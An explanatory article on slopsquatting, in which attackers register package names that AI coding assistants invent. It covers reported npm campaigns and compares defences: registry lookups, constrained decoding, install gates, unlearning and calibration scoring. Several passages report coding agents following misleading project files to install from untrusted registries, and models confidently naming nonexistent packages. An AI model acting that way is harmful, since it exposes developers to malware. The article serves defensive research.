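In April 2025, the market research company IDC wrote that no real attack of this kind was known. A few months later, criminals began the PhantomRaven campaign. According to Particle.news' *‘PhantomRaven’ Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages*, which summarises a report by the security company Koi, the attackers relied on slopsquatting and their packages were downloaded more than 86,000 times.

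Some of these downloads came from machines that fetch every new package. Eriksen estimates that they download a package 60 to 100 times on its first day, which comes to about 7,600 to 12,600 downloads for 126 packages. They probably fetch each new version too, but developers and their build systems may still account for tens of thousands of downloads. We can't tell from the count how many of them got the name from a model. In a separate post, Aikido calls another malicious npm package, unused-imports, "potentially an intentional slopsquatting attack". npm now holds that name, so nobody else can register it.

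The largest campaign linked to invented names took place in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages that gave attackers remote access to Windows, Mac and Linux computers and stole data from them. According to Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026), the packages appeared between 4 and 6 August. Sonatype later counted 846 packages, spread across many npm accounts, in *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026).

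Accounts differ on where the names came from. Loupia's headline states as a fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations, but Paul McCarty, the researcher behind the original report, said only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) describes them as imitations of popular packages, which would make this ordinary typosquatting. Whoever published hundreds of names in two days could also have been relying on quantity, since an attacker who knew which names models repeat would need far fewer.

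Two further reports are harder to assess. OpenSourceMalware, the platform McCarty works for, cites an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an example of attackers using an invented name. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package. The engineer looked at its source, saw that the repository was only a few days old, and did not install it. Churchill's account is second-hand and doesn't name the package, so outsiders can't check whether a model had invented the name before the attacker registered it.

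### Mostly potential or under-detected?

A confirmed slopsquatting attack would need evidence on three points. No public case has all of them.

| Case | Did models produce the name before anyone registered it? | Did it carry malware? | Did anyone install it on a model's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | yes | no | probably, number unknown |
| react-codeshift | yes | no | probably a few agents |
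| Churilov's npm case | yes | yes | unknown |
| PhantomRaven | Koi believes so | yes | unknown |
| August 2026 campaign | disputed | yes | unknown |
| Softjourn | not shown | reportedly | no, the engineer stopped |

The threat may still be mostly potential. Lanyado explained the idea publicly in 2023, and more than three years later nobody has documented a complete attack on a victim. Attackers have other methods that work, such as taking over a package that people already use. Published counts of malicious packages can also exaggerate crime. OpenSourceMalware reports that bug-bounty researchers, who look for security flaws for rewards, accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

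However, successful attacks would be easy to miss. A registry records that someone downloaded a package but not why, and a developer who finds malware may no longer have the conversation in which an assistant suggested it. Investigators may then record the case as typosquatting or just as a malicious package. In the llms.txt experiment, the researchers learned what triggered the installations only because they had built their packages to report it.

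The absence of a documented victim is therefore weak evidence that there are none. It does suggest that attacks are not very frequent, because security companies look for malicious packages every day and have a commercial interest in publicising a clear case. Attacks through invented names probably happen, but they currently seem to account for a small part of the malware on the registries.

A larger version of Churilov's experiment could provide better evidence if researchers also inspected every package that someone registers and added a control group of equally plausible names that models do not produce. If attackers are collecting invented names, malware should appear more often under those names than under the control names.

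The registries could also help, because when a developer or an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the package manager still sends them a request. PyPI and npm could count these failed requests for names that models are known to invent. The counts would indicate how many victims an attacker could expect from registering each name. A name with almost no requests would pose little risk, even if every model invented it.

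For past campaigns, researchers could ask ordinary programming questions of models whose training ended before the attackers registered the names, and see whether the same names come up. Churilov's run of almost 200,000 responses cost about $1,160, so a test of the August 2026 names should be affordable. It would show whether models produce the names, but not whether anyone installed a package because a model suggested it. Investigators would need the logs of the coding agents on infected machines to establish that.

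## The case for checking every name outside the model

Whether a package exists depends on a registry's current list, which changes every day. People who favour outside checks argue that an assistant should therefore look names up instead of relying on its training. Even a model that had memorised all of PyPI would miss every package added or removed after its training data ended.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *PackMonitor* that package names are unusually easy facts to check. PyPI publishes all of its names, so a program can check whether any given name is registered, whereas nobody has a complete list of true statements about history or medicine. Better training and prompting only make invented names rarer, and attackers can use those that remain. *Refusing the Impossible*, which tested models with up to 671 billion parameters, concludes that checking names against registries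 or a similar source "remains necessary regardless of model size".

An engineer can give the model information about real packages before it answers, restrict which package names it can produce as it writes, have the agent look the name up afterwards, or block the install command until the name has been checked.

### Retrieval before generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds descriptions of real packages to the prompt. An engineer first collects names and descriptions from the registry and runs each description through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a developer sends a request, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with every stored description, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

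similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the request and d is a description. The system copies the best matches into the prompt, and then the model answers. If a developer asks for a script that sorts customer emails into categories, the prompt might include scikit-learn and a line about its machine-learning tools. The model can copy that name instead of composing one.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) applies the method to Rust, whose packages are called crates. Models often mistook parts of Rust's standard library, which need no installation, for separate crates. A list of real crates doesn't correct that mistake, so the researchers also used prompts that listed the ten names the model misused most and told it to mark standard-library modules as such.

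RAG helps a model choose a package that suits the task, which a plain lookup can't do. But it doesn't guarantee that the package exists, because the model can still write any name. The search may also miss the right package if its description uses different words from the request. In Liu and colleagues' tests, RAG lowered the hallucination rate of some models and slightly raised that of others.

### Restricting the name during generation

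At each step of the model's writing, PackMonitor removes the tokens that can't lead to a registered package name. The model doesn't need retraining.

The checker first has to detect when the model is writing a package name. A parser sorts the output into ordinary text, ordinary code and install commands as the model writes it. The parser does not intervene until `pip install` appears in a code block, and then it treats each word up to the end of the line as a package name.

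Next, the software works out which tokens to allow. Liu and colleagues compiled the 706,618 names then on PyPI into a deterministic finite automaton, which works like a branching map. Each point represents the letters written so far, and its branches are the letters that can follow. A token usually contains several letters, so the software traces them one at a time and allows the token only if the path stays on the map. After `scikit-`, for example, it allows both `learn` and `image`. It allows a space or line break only once the letters form a complete name.

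Finally, PackMonitor sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

P′(t | text so far) = P(t | text so far) / α

where t is an allowed token and α is the total probability that the model gave to all allowed tokens. However strongly the model favours an unregistered name, it can no longer write it after `pip install`.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models from 2023–24, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on coding tasks from HFuzzer, which uses a second model to keep generating new ones. Without PackMonitor, 3.25% to 8.39% of the models' package mentions were invented, compared with none when it was used. The rate also fell to zero on the Python prompts of Spracklen and colleagues, where two of the models had invented 16.14% and 26.28% of their packages without it. PackMonitor's design guarantees these zeros as long as its package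 list is correct, so they are evidence that the software works but little evidence that the recommendations are good.

The constraint made responses 7% to 28% slower, adding 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. The paper's text gives the worst case as about 0.2 seconds, but its timings for CodeLlama show 0.58. Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds, so PackMonitor builds it once and then loads the stored copy in under a tenth of a second. Without the stored copy, responses took 2.8 to 6.2 times as long as normal.

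Scores on the HumanEval coding benchmark did not change. This is reassuring about the parser, but HumanEval asks for single functions and gives a model little reason to write an install command, so the constraint would rarely have been active.

The guarantee covers `pip install` commands in chat answers. Liu and colleagues did not test coding agents or files that list a project's packages, such as `requirements.txt`. An import statement can still contain an invented name, which a developer may try to install by hand. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so the company that runs a commercial model would probably have to build in the check.

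### Real names for the wrong package

If the model's first choice doesn't exist, PackMonitor makes it write something else, and that may be a real package that does the wrong job. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. One of them, Jia Li, had already worked on the same problem with function names. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give an example in which a developer needs the rank of a matrix and uses version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library:

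| Function | In PyTorch 2.0? | Model's own probability | Probability under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The second function is correct, and the model rated it almost 100 times as likely as the third, which multiplies a matrix by itself. Yet the constraint makes the third the most likely answer. The software chooses one token at a time, and it allows `matrix` because other valid names begin with it. It rules out `rank`, to which the model gives 99.59%, only after it has written `matrix_`. It can't go back, so it scales up the remaining 0.41%, which makes `power` the most likely next token.

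*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls α the "feasible mass" and shows how the distortion builds up. The probability of a valid name is divided by α at every step:

P′(name) = P(name) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

In the PyTorch example, α is about 0.004 after `matrix_`, which by itself makes `matrix_power` about 240 times more likely.

AdapTrack deals with this by backtracking. When most of the probability is on forbidden tokens, it can discard what it has written and try another beginning. In the example, it cuts the chance of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. On real code from GitHub, it improved on ordinary constrained decoding by up to 39%. The same technique should work for package names, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

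Backtracking can't help if no registered package does what the developer needs. PackMonitor's rules require at least one complete name after `pip install`, so the model can't leave the command empty. A better design might use α as a warning. If nearly all of the probability was on forbidden tokens, the model was about to invent a name, and the assistant could tell the developer that it found no suitable package.

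"Zero hallucinations" therefore means only that every name was on the list. Checking names against the list could make some mistakes harder to notice, because an unregistered name causes an error while an unsuitable package installs normally. Any existence check would accept sklearn, for instance, a deprecated placeholder on PyPI that tells people to install scikit-learn. It had about 1.8 million downloads in 30 days, according to Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*.

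### Lookups after the model has answered

A simpler method is to let the model write freely and check the names afterwards. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes such a system for models that run on a developer's own computer. The system collects names from import statements and install commands, matches module names to package names, and checks the package names. If a name looks invented, the system reruns the model at a temperature of 0.7, then 1.0, then 1.2, and finally passes the task to another model. A higher temperature makes a different answer more likely but also tends to produce more invented names, so the system has to check every new attempt.

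Coding agents can look up a package themselves by querying the registry or running `pip index versions`, which lists the package's available versions. They can also search the web, which can help them find out which package they need. Spira and colleagues provide the best measurements of how well searching works, although they tested code repositories rather than packages. Their agents were nearly always right about a repository's address after a search and nearly always wrong without one. But Cursor CLI skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address.

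How often an agent searched depended on both the model and the application. These are the results for ten recent repositories:

| Application and model | Runs with a search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI, four Gemini and GPT models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 82% |

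The wording of the request mattered just as much. When the researchers told Cursor CLI to "clone" (download) a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and got 12% of the addresses wrong. When they asked it to print the clone command instead, it searched in 2% of runs and got 98% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, searched more often when asked to print the command, so a developer couldn't be expected to guess which phrasing is safe.

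Cursor CLI still gave a wrong address in 62 of the 939 runs with a search. Many of these errors involved one project, because other projects had similar names. An agent can look up an exact package name in the registry, which should make this part of the problem easier, but it still has to choose the right package.

Park's tests for Trend Micro are weak evidence that validation tools work for packages, although Cursor with three extra tools invented the fewest names in them. Trend Micro sells security products and has an interest in showing that agents need more protection. The choice of the ten worst tasks is one problem with the comparison, and there are others.

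Park reports that Cursor validated each package against a live index, but none of the three extra tools listed in the report was a registry check. They provided documentation, searched the web and broke tasks into steps. Cursor also chose its own model for each request, so the difference could be due to the model.

The tasks are another problem. A language model wrote them after being told to ask for the latest libraries, and some require libraries that don't exist. In three of the five examples of agents' mistakes that Park prints, every nonexistent package came from the task's wording. The agents should have noticed, but they were accepting names from the task rather than inventing their own. The results suggest that searching helps with packages too, but they don't show how much.

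### Gates at the install command

A gate intercepts an install command before it runs. It works even if the model never thought of checking the name.

A gate that checks only whether a name exists adds little at installation, because installing an unregistered name fails anyway. Bagmar and Saraf saw this happen in Rust, where two of three models corrected a misspelled package name only because the build had failed. An existence check is more useful earlier, before an invented name gets into code or instructions that somebody may follow months later. The name react-codeshift had spread to 237 repositories by the time Eriksen registered it. A gate at installation also needs to check details such as the package's age and whether anyone has reported it as malicious.

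Bagmar and Saraf built such a gate for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. Before a `pip install` command runs, the gate checks whether the package exists, how old it is, whether its name is suspiciously close to another package's, and whether the requested version has known vulnerabilities. Three further checks look for commands, files and settings that would make pip download from an untrusted source. If any check fails, the gate blocks the command.

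The gate caught ten of the eleven attacks it was meant to stop. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a real but unrelated package, though the agents all refused to install it. The gate also wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, including tomli, whose name is one letter longer than toml. The researchers designed the gate around these attacks, so it may do worse on new ones.

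All the attacks used misleading project files rather than names that a model had invented. In a separate test, a project used the popular package Celery, but its documentation didn't name a package to install. All seven models gave the right name every time.

Bagmar and Saraf tested four leading coding agents (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) for a paper published in July 2026. None of the versions they tested automatically queried PyPI before installing a package. Claude Code asked the user to approve commands, while they ran the other three with settings that allowed immediate execution. In all four, safety depended on the model's judgement or on a person reading the command.

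Some platforms run automatic checks, but mostly for known threats. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that the agent would check new dependencies against the GitHub Advisory Database, a list of known vulnerabilities and malware. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extended the check in June to Claude and Codex agents working in GitHub repositories. An unregistered name would normally have no entry in such a database, so the check is unlikely to flag it. The check also runs after the agent has written the code, and the agent may have installed the package by then.

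Replit's *Package Firewall* blocks the installation of packages that the security company Socket has flagged as malicious or compromised. It is on by default for Replit's agent and for users of its coding platform. Its protection against a newly registered name depends on how quickly Socket flags the package.

### Practical objections

Companies often keep their own packages on private registries. A check against PyPI alone would reject these or, worse, accept a stranger's package with the same name. The check therefore has to use the registries the project is supposed to use. PackMonitor can work from a custom list, which may include private packages. Bagmar and Saraf suggest accepting private registries that the developer has configured, but blocking any unfamiliar source until the developer confirms it. The agent shouldn't take the list of trusted registries from the project's files, because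 an attacker may have edited them. Most of the agents in their tests installed packages from an untrusted registry when the project's files specified one.

The assistant can check package names offline against a stored list, since 700,000 names take up only about ten megabytes as plain text. A developer without a connection also can't install anything from PyPI, so an invented name does no immediate harm.

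A stored list goes out of date, so a check against it rejects packages newer than the list and accepts ones the registry has since removed. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates, and PackMonitor could rebuild its map every day because the build takes a few seconds. The assistant could also check a rejected name against the live registry before deciding. A short delay before accepting new packages may even be useful, because a name that appeared yesterday could be an attacker's, and checking that it is registered can't rule that out.

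Lookups usually take little time. An agent needs one request for each new package, and pip contacts the registry during installation anyway. How the gate handles a failed lookup matters more. *Claude's Dependency Hook*, a post on a personal blog, describes a gate that lets the installation go ahead if Socket's tool is missing or the network times out, because the writer didn't want an outage to interrupt Claude's work. It would be safer to stop and ask the developer, who otherwise may not notice that the protection is gone.

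The most serious objection is that agents skip optional tools. GitHub (2026) offers agents a tool that scans dependencies for vulnerabilities, but somebody has to enable it, and it runs when the user asks for a check. General instructions to be careful are also unreliable. When Bagmar and Saraf told three Codex models to watch for suspicious package sources, detection of a hidden source rose from 0% to as much as 93%, but detection of a vulnerable package version stayed at 0%. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a prompt that mentioned versions raised detection from two runs in ten to all ten.

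Spira and colleagues propose building the search into the download tool, so that the agent can't fetch anything without searching first. They did not test this, but it would remove the dependence on model and phrasing that they measured. A gate on the install command does the same for packages if it covers every way of installing them. Bagmar and Saraf's gate reads the text of `pip install` commands, so it misses `uv sync`, which installs whatever a project file lists without naming any package on the command line. They recommend that a finished product check every package the installer is about to download.

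## The case for training invented names out of the model

A registry check can reject an invented package name, but it doesn't change the model, so the model is just as likely to produce that name for the next developer, who may have no check. People who favour training want to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that everyone who uses the model benefits without setting anything up.

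Training is most valuable where nobody can enforce a check that packages exist. A company that releases an open model cannot control the software people run it with. Invented names also get into documentation and instruction files, as react-codeshift did, long before anyone types an install command.

Retraining helps only people who use the new version, though, so anyone still running downloaded copies of the old one would get the same mistakes. Each company would also have to retrain its own models, since different models mostly invent different names.

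Training is feasible because models repeat many of the same invented names, and further training can make those names less likely. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 45% of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, and about 60% came back at least once in ten attempts. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning on answers that contained only real packages, which reduced the number of invented names but also made the models worse at coding. Newer methods try to change only the package names.

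### How Adaptive Unlearning works

Machine unlearning is training that removes something specific from a model, such as a copyrighted text. It usually starts from a fixed list of things to remove. Nobody can list every name a model might invent, because a new prompt can always bring out new ones. Adaptive Unlearning, a method from May 2026, therefore keeps looking for mistakes as it trains:

1. The model writes Python code for a prompt. It then answers two questions: which packages does the code need, and which packages would be useful for the task?
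2. A program compares every name in the answers with a saved copy of PyPI's package list.
3. The program sorts the tokens of each answer into three groups: parts of real names, parts of invented names, and everything else. Training makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, and holds the third steady.
4. The model trains on the same sorted answers several times before it writes new ones.
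5. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the program rewords it. The new prompt asks for different code that needs similar packages.

The third group includes tokens such as the commas between names and the words around them. In an early version, the developers gave these tokens no training signal. The model became incoherent and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

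A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Adaptive Unlearning adds up one loss for each group:

L = λ_retain × L_retain + λ_forget × L_forget + λ_reg × L_reg

The three λs are weights that set how much each part counts. By default, λ_forget is 1.25 and the other two are 1. The loss for real names is

L_retain = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to this token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over the tokens in real names. It shrinks as they become more likely. L_reg is the same formula applied to the third group, so the model practises writing the ordinary text that it would have written anyway.

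The loss for invented names comes from a method called negative preference optimization. For a single invented name, it simplifies to

L_forget = log(1 + r^β), with r = p(name) / p_ref(name)

Here p(name) is the probability that the model in training gives the invented name, and p_ref(name) is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it. The constant β controls the strength of suppression. At first the two models agree, so r is 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, a name that has become a hundred times less likely has a loss of only 0.01, so suppressing it further barely reduces the loss. Gradient ascent, an older technique, has no such limit and can ruin a model by pushing too far.

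Every token belongs to exactly one group, so training never pushes the same token up and down at once.

### What Adaptive Unlearning achieved

The developers tested two open DeepSeek Coder models from 2024, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. They also tried training with only half of the method, either reinforcing real names or suppressing invented ones. The coding score is the average over HumanEval, a similar set of short Python problems called MBPP, and stricter versions of both.

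| Training | 7B: invented names | 7B: coding score | 16B: invented names | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Reinforcing real names only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| Suppressing invented names only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

Adaptive Unlearning cut the hallucination rate by 88% for the smaller model and 78% for the larger one. The smaller model's coding scores did not drop, but the larger model's fell by about four points on average. On HumanEval, the larger model fell from 81.1% to 73.2%, solving 13 fewer of the 164 problems. Gradient ascent left the larger model with a higher hallucination rate (13.75%) than Adaptive Unlearning did, but also a higher coding score (77.35). A company that cares most about good code might prefer gradient ascent.

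The combined method may be less effective than the table suggests. For the 7B model, the developers trained it with a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times as high as for either half alone, and with more passes over each set of answers. For the 16B model, the suppression-only version had a higher learning rate than the combined method and as many passes, and it came within a percentage point of the combined method. The combined method's main advantage there was better code, which may be partly due to its lower learning rate.

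The test was also small and close to the training material. Its 40 prompts were reworded from 20 that the developers had chosen because the model's first answer to each contained at least one real and one invented package. Training used the same 20 tasks, so the results show only that the model could handle new wording, which is easier than handling new tasks. Rewording prompts during training lowered the rate from 10.7% to 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt, but the rate was 6.3% with ten.

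Small changes in the set-up moved the results by several percentage points. In a separate experiment on the number of passes, the rate was 13.8% with one pass, 4.0% with 14 and 5.7% with 20, although the run that produced the 2.56% rate also used 20. All of these runs except the single-pass one showed a large reduction, but 2.56% is probably near the low end of what repeat runs would give.

To look for side effects, the developers measured how far the model's token probabilities had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For the 7B model it was 0.08 on code, 0.99 on ordinary instructions and 1.42 on package recommendations. The model's code had hardly changed, but its answers to ordinary instructions had changed quite a lot for an edit that the developers call "surgical". Coding benchmarks don't measure whether those answers got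 worse.

One of their examples shows a further limit of the training labels, which, like a registry check, indicate whether a name exists but not whether it suits the task. For a prompt about a fast web framework, the probabilities of two invented names fell almost to zero during training, while those of uvicorn and wsgiref rose to near certainty. uvicorn is a popular web server, but wsgiref comes with Python, so a developer has no reason to install it. It counted as a success because PyPI lists a package of that name.

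### Editing a few parts of the model

Adaptive Unlearning adjusts every weight in the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presents BOUND, a method that changes far less of the model. BOUND comes from a different group than PackMonitor.

Model editing normally corrects single facts, such as the name of a country's president. An invented package has no single correct replacement, and the same response often contains real packages too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a blurred boundary between valid and invalid names. The model can produce the names of some suitable packages but doesn't reliably separate them from plausible inventions.

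BOUND first finds where in the model to intervene. It runs prompts that often cause invented names through the unchanged model and scores how much more likely the model is to produce the invented names than the real ones. It then calculates which weight matrices, the large tables of numbers in each layer, affect this score most, and selects five out of more than 200. It leaves these matrices unchanged and attaches a small trainable add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to each.

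The adapters train on a loss that resembles that of Adaptive Unlearning:

L = 1.0 × L_valid + 0.15 × L_hall + 0.03 × L_loc

L_valid rewards lists of real packages in the same way as L_retain. L_hall is the average of −log(1 − p(h)) over the invented names h, where p(h) is the model's length-adjusted probability of starting a package list with h. L_loc is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models on the original prompt and on prompts about real packages, so it penalises unnecessary changes.

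The researchers edited three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: DeepSeek Coder from 2023, Llama 3.1 from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025. For each model they kept only prompts for which more than half of five responses contained an invented package. They used 50 prompts for each edit, repeated the experiment with four different sets of 50, and tested on the remaining 409 to 934 prompts. For install commands and code, they drew 100 of those remaining prompts. These are the averages for the three models:

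| What the model had to write | Invented names, before | After | Responses with a real package, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package list, prompts used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Package list, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| Install command, new prompts | 33.4% | 22.0% | 63.2% | 71.3% |
| Code, new prompts | 26.2% | 22.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |

The method clearly works on package lists, including for prompts that weren't in the training data. It helps much less with code, which is what developers usually ask for. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented package names in code fell only from 26.4% to 25.4%. Adaptive Unlearning trained and tested its models on package lists, so its results may also be weaker for code.

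The true effect on code may be somewhat larger than the table shows. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used the unedited model to turn the module names in the code into package names, and any package it invented at this stage counted as the edited model's mistake.

The last two columns matter because a model can avoid inventing packages by not naming any. After an edit with ROME, an older method for editing single facts, Llama 3.1 wrote neither invented nor real package names in its install commands. BOUND mostly avoids this problem, although the share of Qwen3's lists for new prompts that named a real package fell from 80% to 74%.

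All three parts of the loss seem to be necessary. On a sample of 100 new prompts, leaving out L_valid reduced the share of responses with a real package from 82% to 15%. Leaving out either L_hall or L_loc raised the hallucination rate to 56%, which is higher than the rate for the unedited models. The L_loc result is surprising because that term has a weight of only 0.03, and somebody should repeat the experiment.

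The edit had little effect on coding ability. HumanEval scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.6 points.

### Packages published after training

Liu and colleagues, who developed PackMonitor, object that training data without invented names is expensive to produce and hard to keep current as registries change. Adaptive Unlearning reduces the expense by having a program do all the labelling. But it and BOUND both reinforce only real names that the model already produces, which won't include a package published last month.

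Supporters of training can reply that a model doesn't have to know every package to stop inventing names. If it has never seen the newest library for a task, it can recommend an older one that works. That is reasonable for most requests, but some products are so new that only a new package supports them. Models also invent names more often on recent topics, so training most needs to work there. Neither study reports separate results for such prompts.

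BOUND's labels could even make things worse for new packages. BOUND treats a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's training data ended, so later packages count as invented even if they are now on PyPI. This rule makes sense because a model that names a later package must have guessed the name. The rule also excludes names that attackers have registered since then, which Adaptive Unlearning would reinforce. However, a model that has learned to avoid later packages might also avoid a new one that the developer mentions or that a web search finds. Researchers could test this by describing a recent package in the prompt and checking whether the edited model uses it.

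Companies could repeat the training regularly. BOUND takes less than two minutes to locate and edit the matrices in models of this size, and produces a 731-kilobyte file. But Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated edits damaged a model's general abilities or made it forget things. A new edit also wouldn't teach the model about new packages, which it would still have to learn about from further training on ordinary text or from retrieved descriptions.

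### Fewer errors and better calibration

Both methods make the model less likely to write an invented package name and more likely to write a real one, but neither involves asking it how sure it is that a package exists. BOUND's developers measure its "boundary" by the names the model writes, although the term suggests an ability to tell real names from invented ones. An edited model might write fewer invented names and still answer yes when a programmer asks whether an invented package exists.

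A made-up example shows how a model can meet one of the two goals, calibration and avoiding invented names, without meeting the other. The model names 1,000 packages before training and 1,000 afterwards, and gives a confidence for each. Before training, it gives 90% confidence to 800 names, of which 720 exist, and 35% to the other 200, of which 70 exist.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
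| Invented names | 210 | 26 |
| Stated confidence | 90% for 800 names, 35% for 200 | 99% for all |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.016 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Invented names missed by checking everything below 50% | 80 | 26 |

Training has made the calibration slightly worse, and the stated confidence no longer helps identify which names are invented. Yet the developer is safer, because 26 invented names get through instead of 80. But anyone who wants to catch those 26 as well would now have to look up all 1,000 names.

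Calibration can also improve without the model getting better at judging when it is unsure. If it had given 95% confidence for every name both before and after training, the gap between its confidence and the share of names that were real would still have shrunk from 16 percentage points to about two, because that share rose.

Research on other tasks suggests that a model can become more accurate while becoming less calibrated. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but later training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes their calibration worse, even when they give more correct answers. The usual example is GPT-4, from 2023. Models trained to follow instructions are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it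 comes from the user. An assistant may therefore be overconfident that a package it has just recommended exists.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares training methods on competition mathematics. A standard method, GRPO, produced as many correct answers as the paper's new method, but the model's confidence gradually became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. (The paper calls this calibration, but its metric, AUC, measures discrimination.) When the models could decline to answer if their confidence was low, the GRPO model's remaining answers were less often correct than those of the model trained with the new method. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that the more accurate of several leading models were not better calibrated.

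None of these results concerns package names. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics also differs from suppressing particular names, so Adaptive Unlearning and BOUND might harm calibration less, or not at all. Asking the models for their confidence before and after training would be an easy way to check.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a language model that makes no errors cannot be calibrated, but it uses a narrow sense of the word. In the paper, calibration is how well the probabilities with which a model writes different texts match the patterns in its training data. This does not cover the percentages a model states when someone asks how sure it is. An assistant could recommend only packages from a database, say "I don't know" to every other request, and never make an error. It would be uncalibrated in the paper's sense, but if it said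 "100%" for each package, it would be perfectly calibrated about whether its packages exist.

Spracklen and colleagues, despite their doubts about checking names, don't expect training to remove every invented one. They point out that at tens of millions of code completions a day, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would produce tens of thousands of invented packages. They also want models to express doubt, because "confident errors are far more dangerous than hesitant ones". Adaptive Unlearning doesn't train models to sound less sure of invented names than of real ones, and on its test prompts the better of the two models still invented about one name in 39.

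## The case for training the model to report its doubt

Adaptive Unlearning leaves some invented package names in a model's answers, and nothing in the answers shows which ones. Supporters of calibration training want the model to tell the developer when it is unsure whether a package exists. They think models sound certain partly because the usual tests reward guessing, so changing how the tests are scored should change this behaviour.

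### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, compares models to students taking exams. Many exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. Of the ten popular AI benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software and accepts a repair only if it passes the tests.

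Suppose a coding task needs a package, and the model can name one that has a 30% chance of existing. The code may pass if the model uses that name, but the model is certain to fail the task if it admits that it doesn't know a suitable package. Companies use scores on such tasks to choose between training methods and model versions, so they tend to keep the models that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

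Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a package name has probability q of existing, the expected score for naming it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for naming the package is positive only when q, the chance that it exists, is greater than the threshold t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% means 9 points. At the 90% threshold, a name with an 80% chance of existing has an expected score of −1, and one with a 95% chance has +0.5.

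The right threshold depends on how the harm from an invented name compares with the benefit of a real one. If a real name saves the developer ten minutes and an invented one wastes one minute, the penalty should be 0.1 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 9%, so the assistant should guess nearly every time. If an attacker may have registered the name, the harm could be thousands of times greater. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the penalty in the prompt so that the model can adjust to it. A company could put its own threshold in its coding assistant's standing instructions, but individual users rarely state one.

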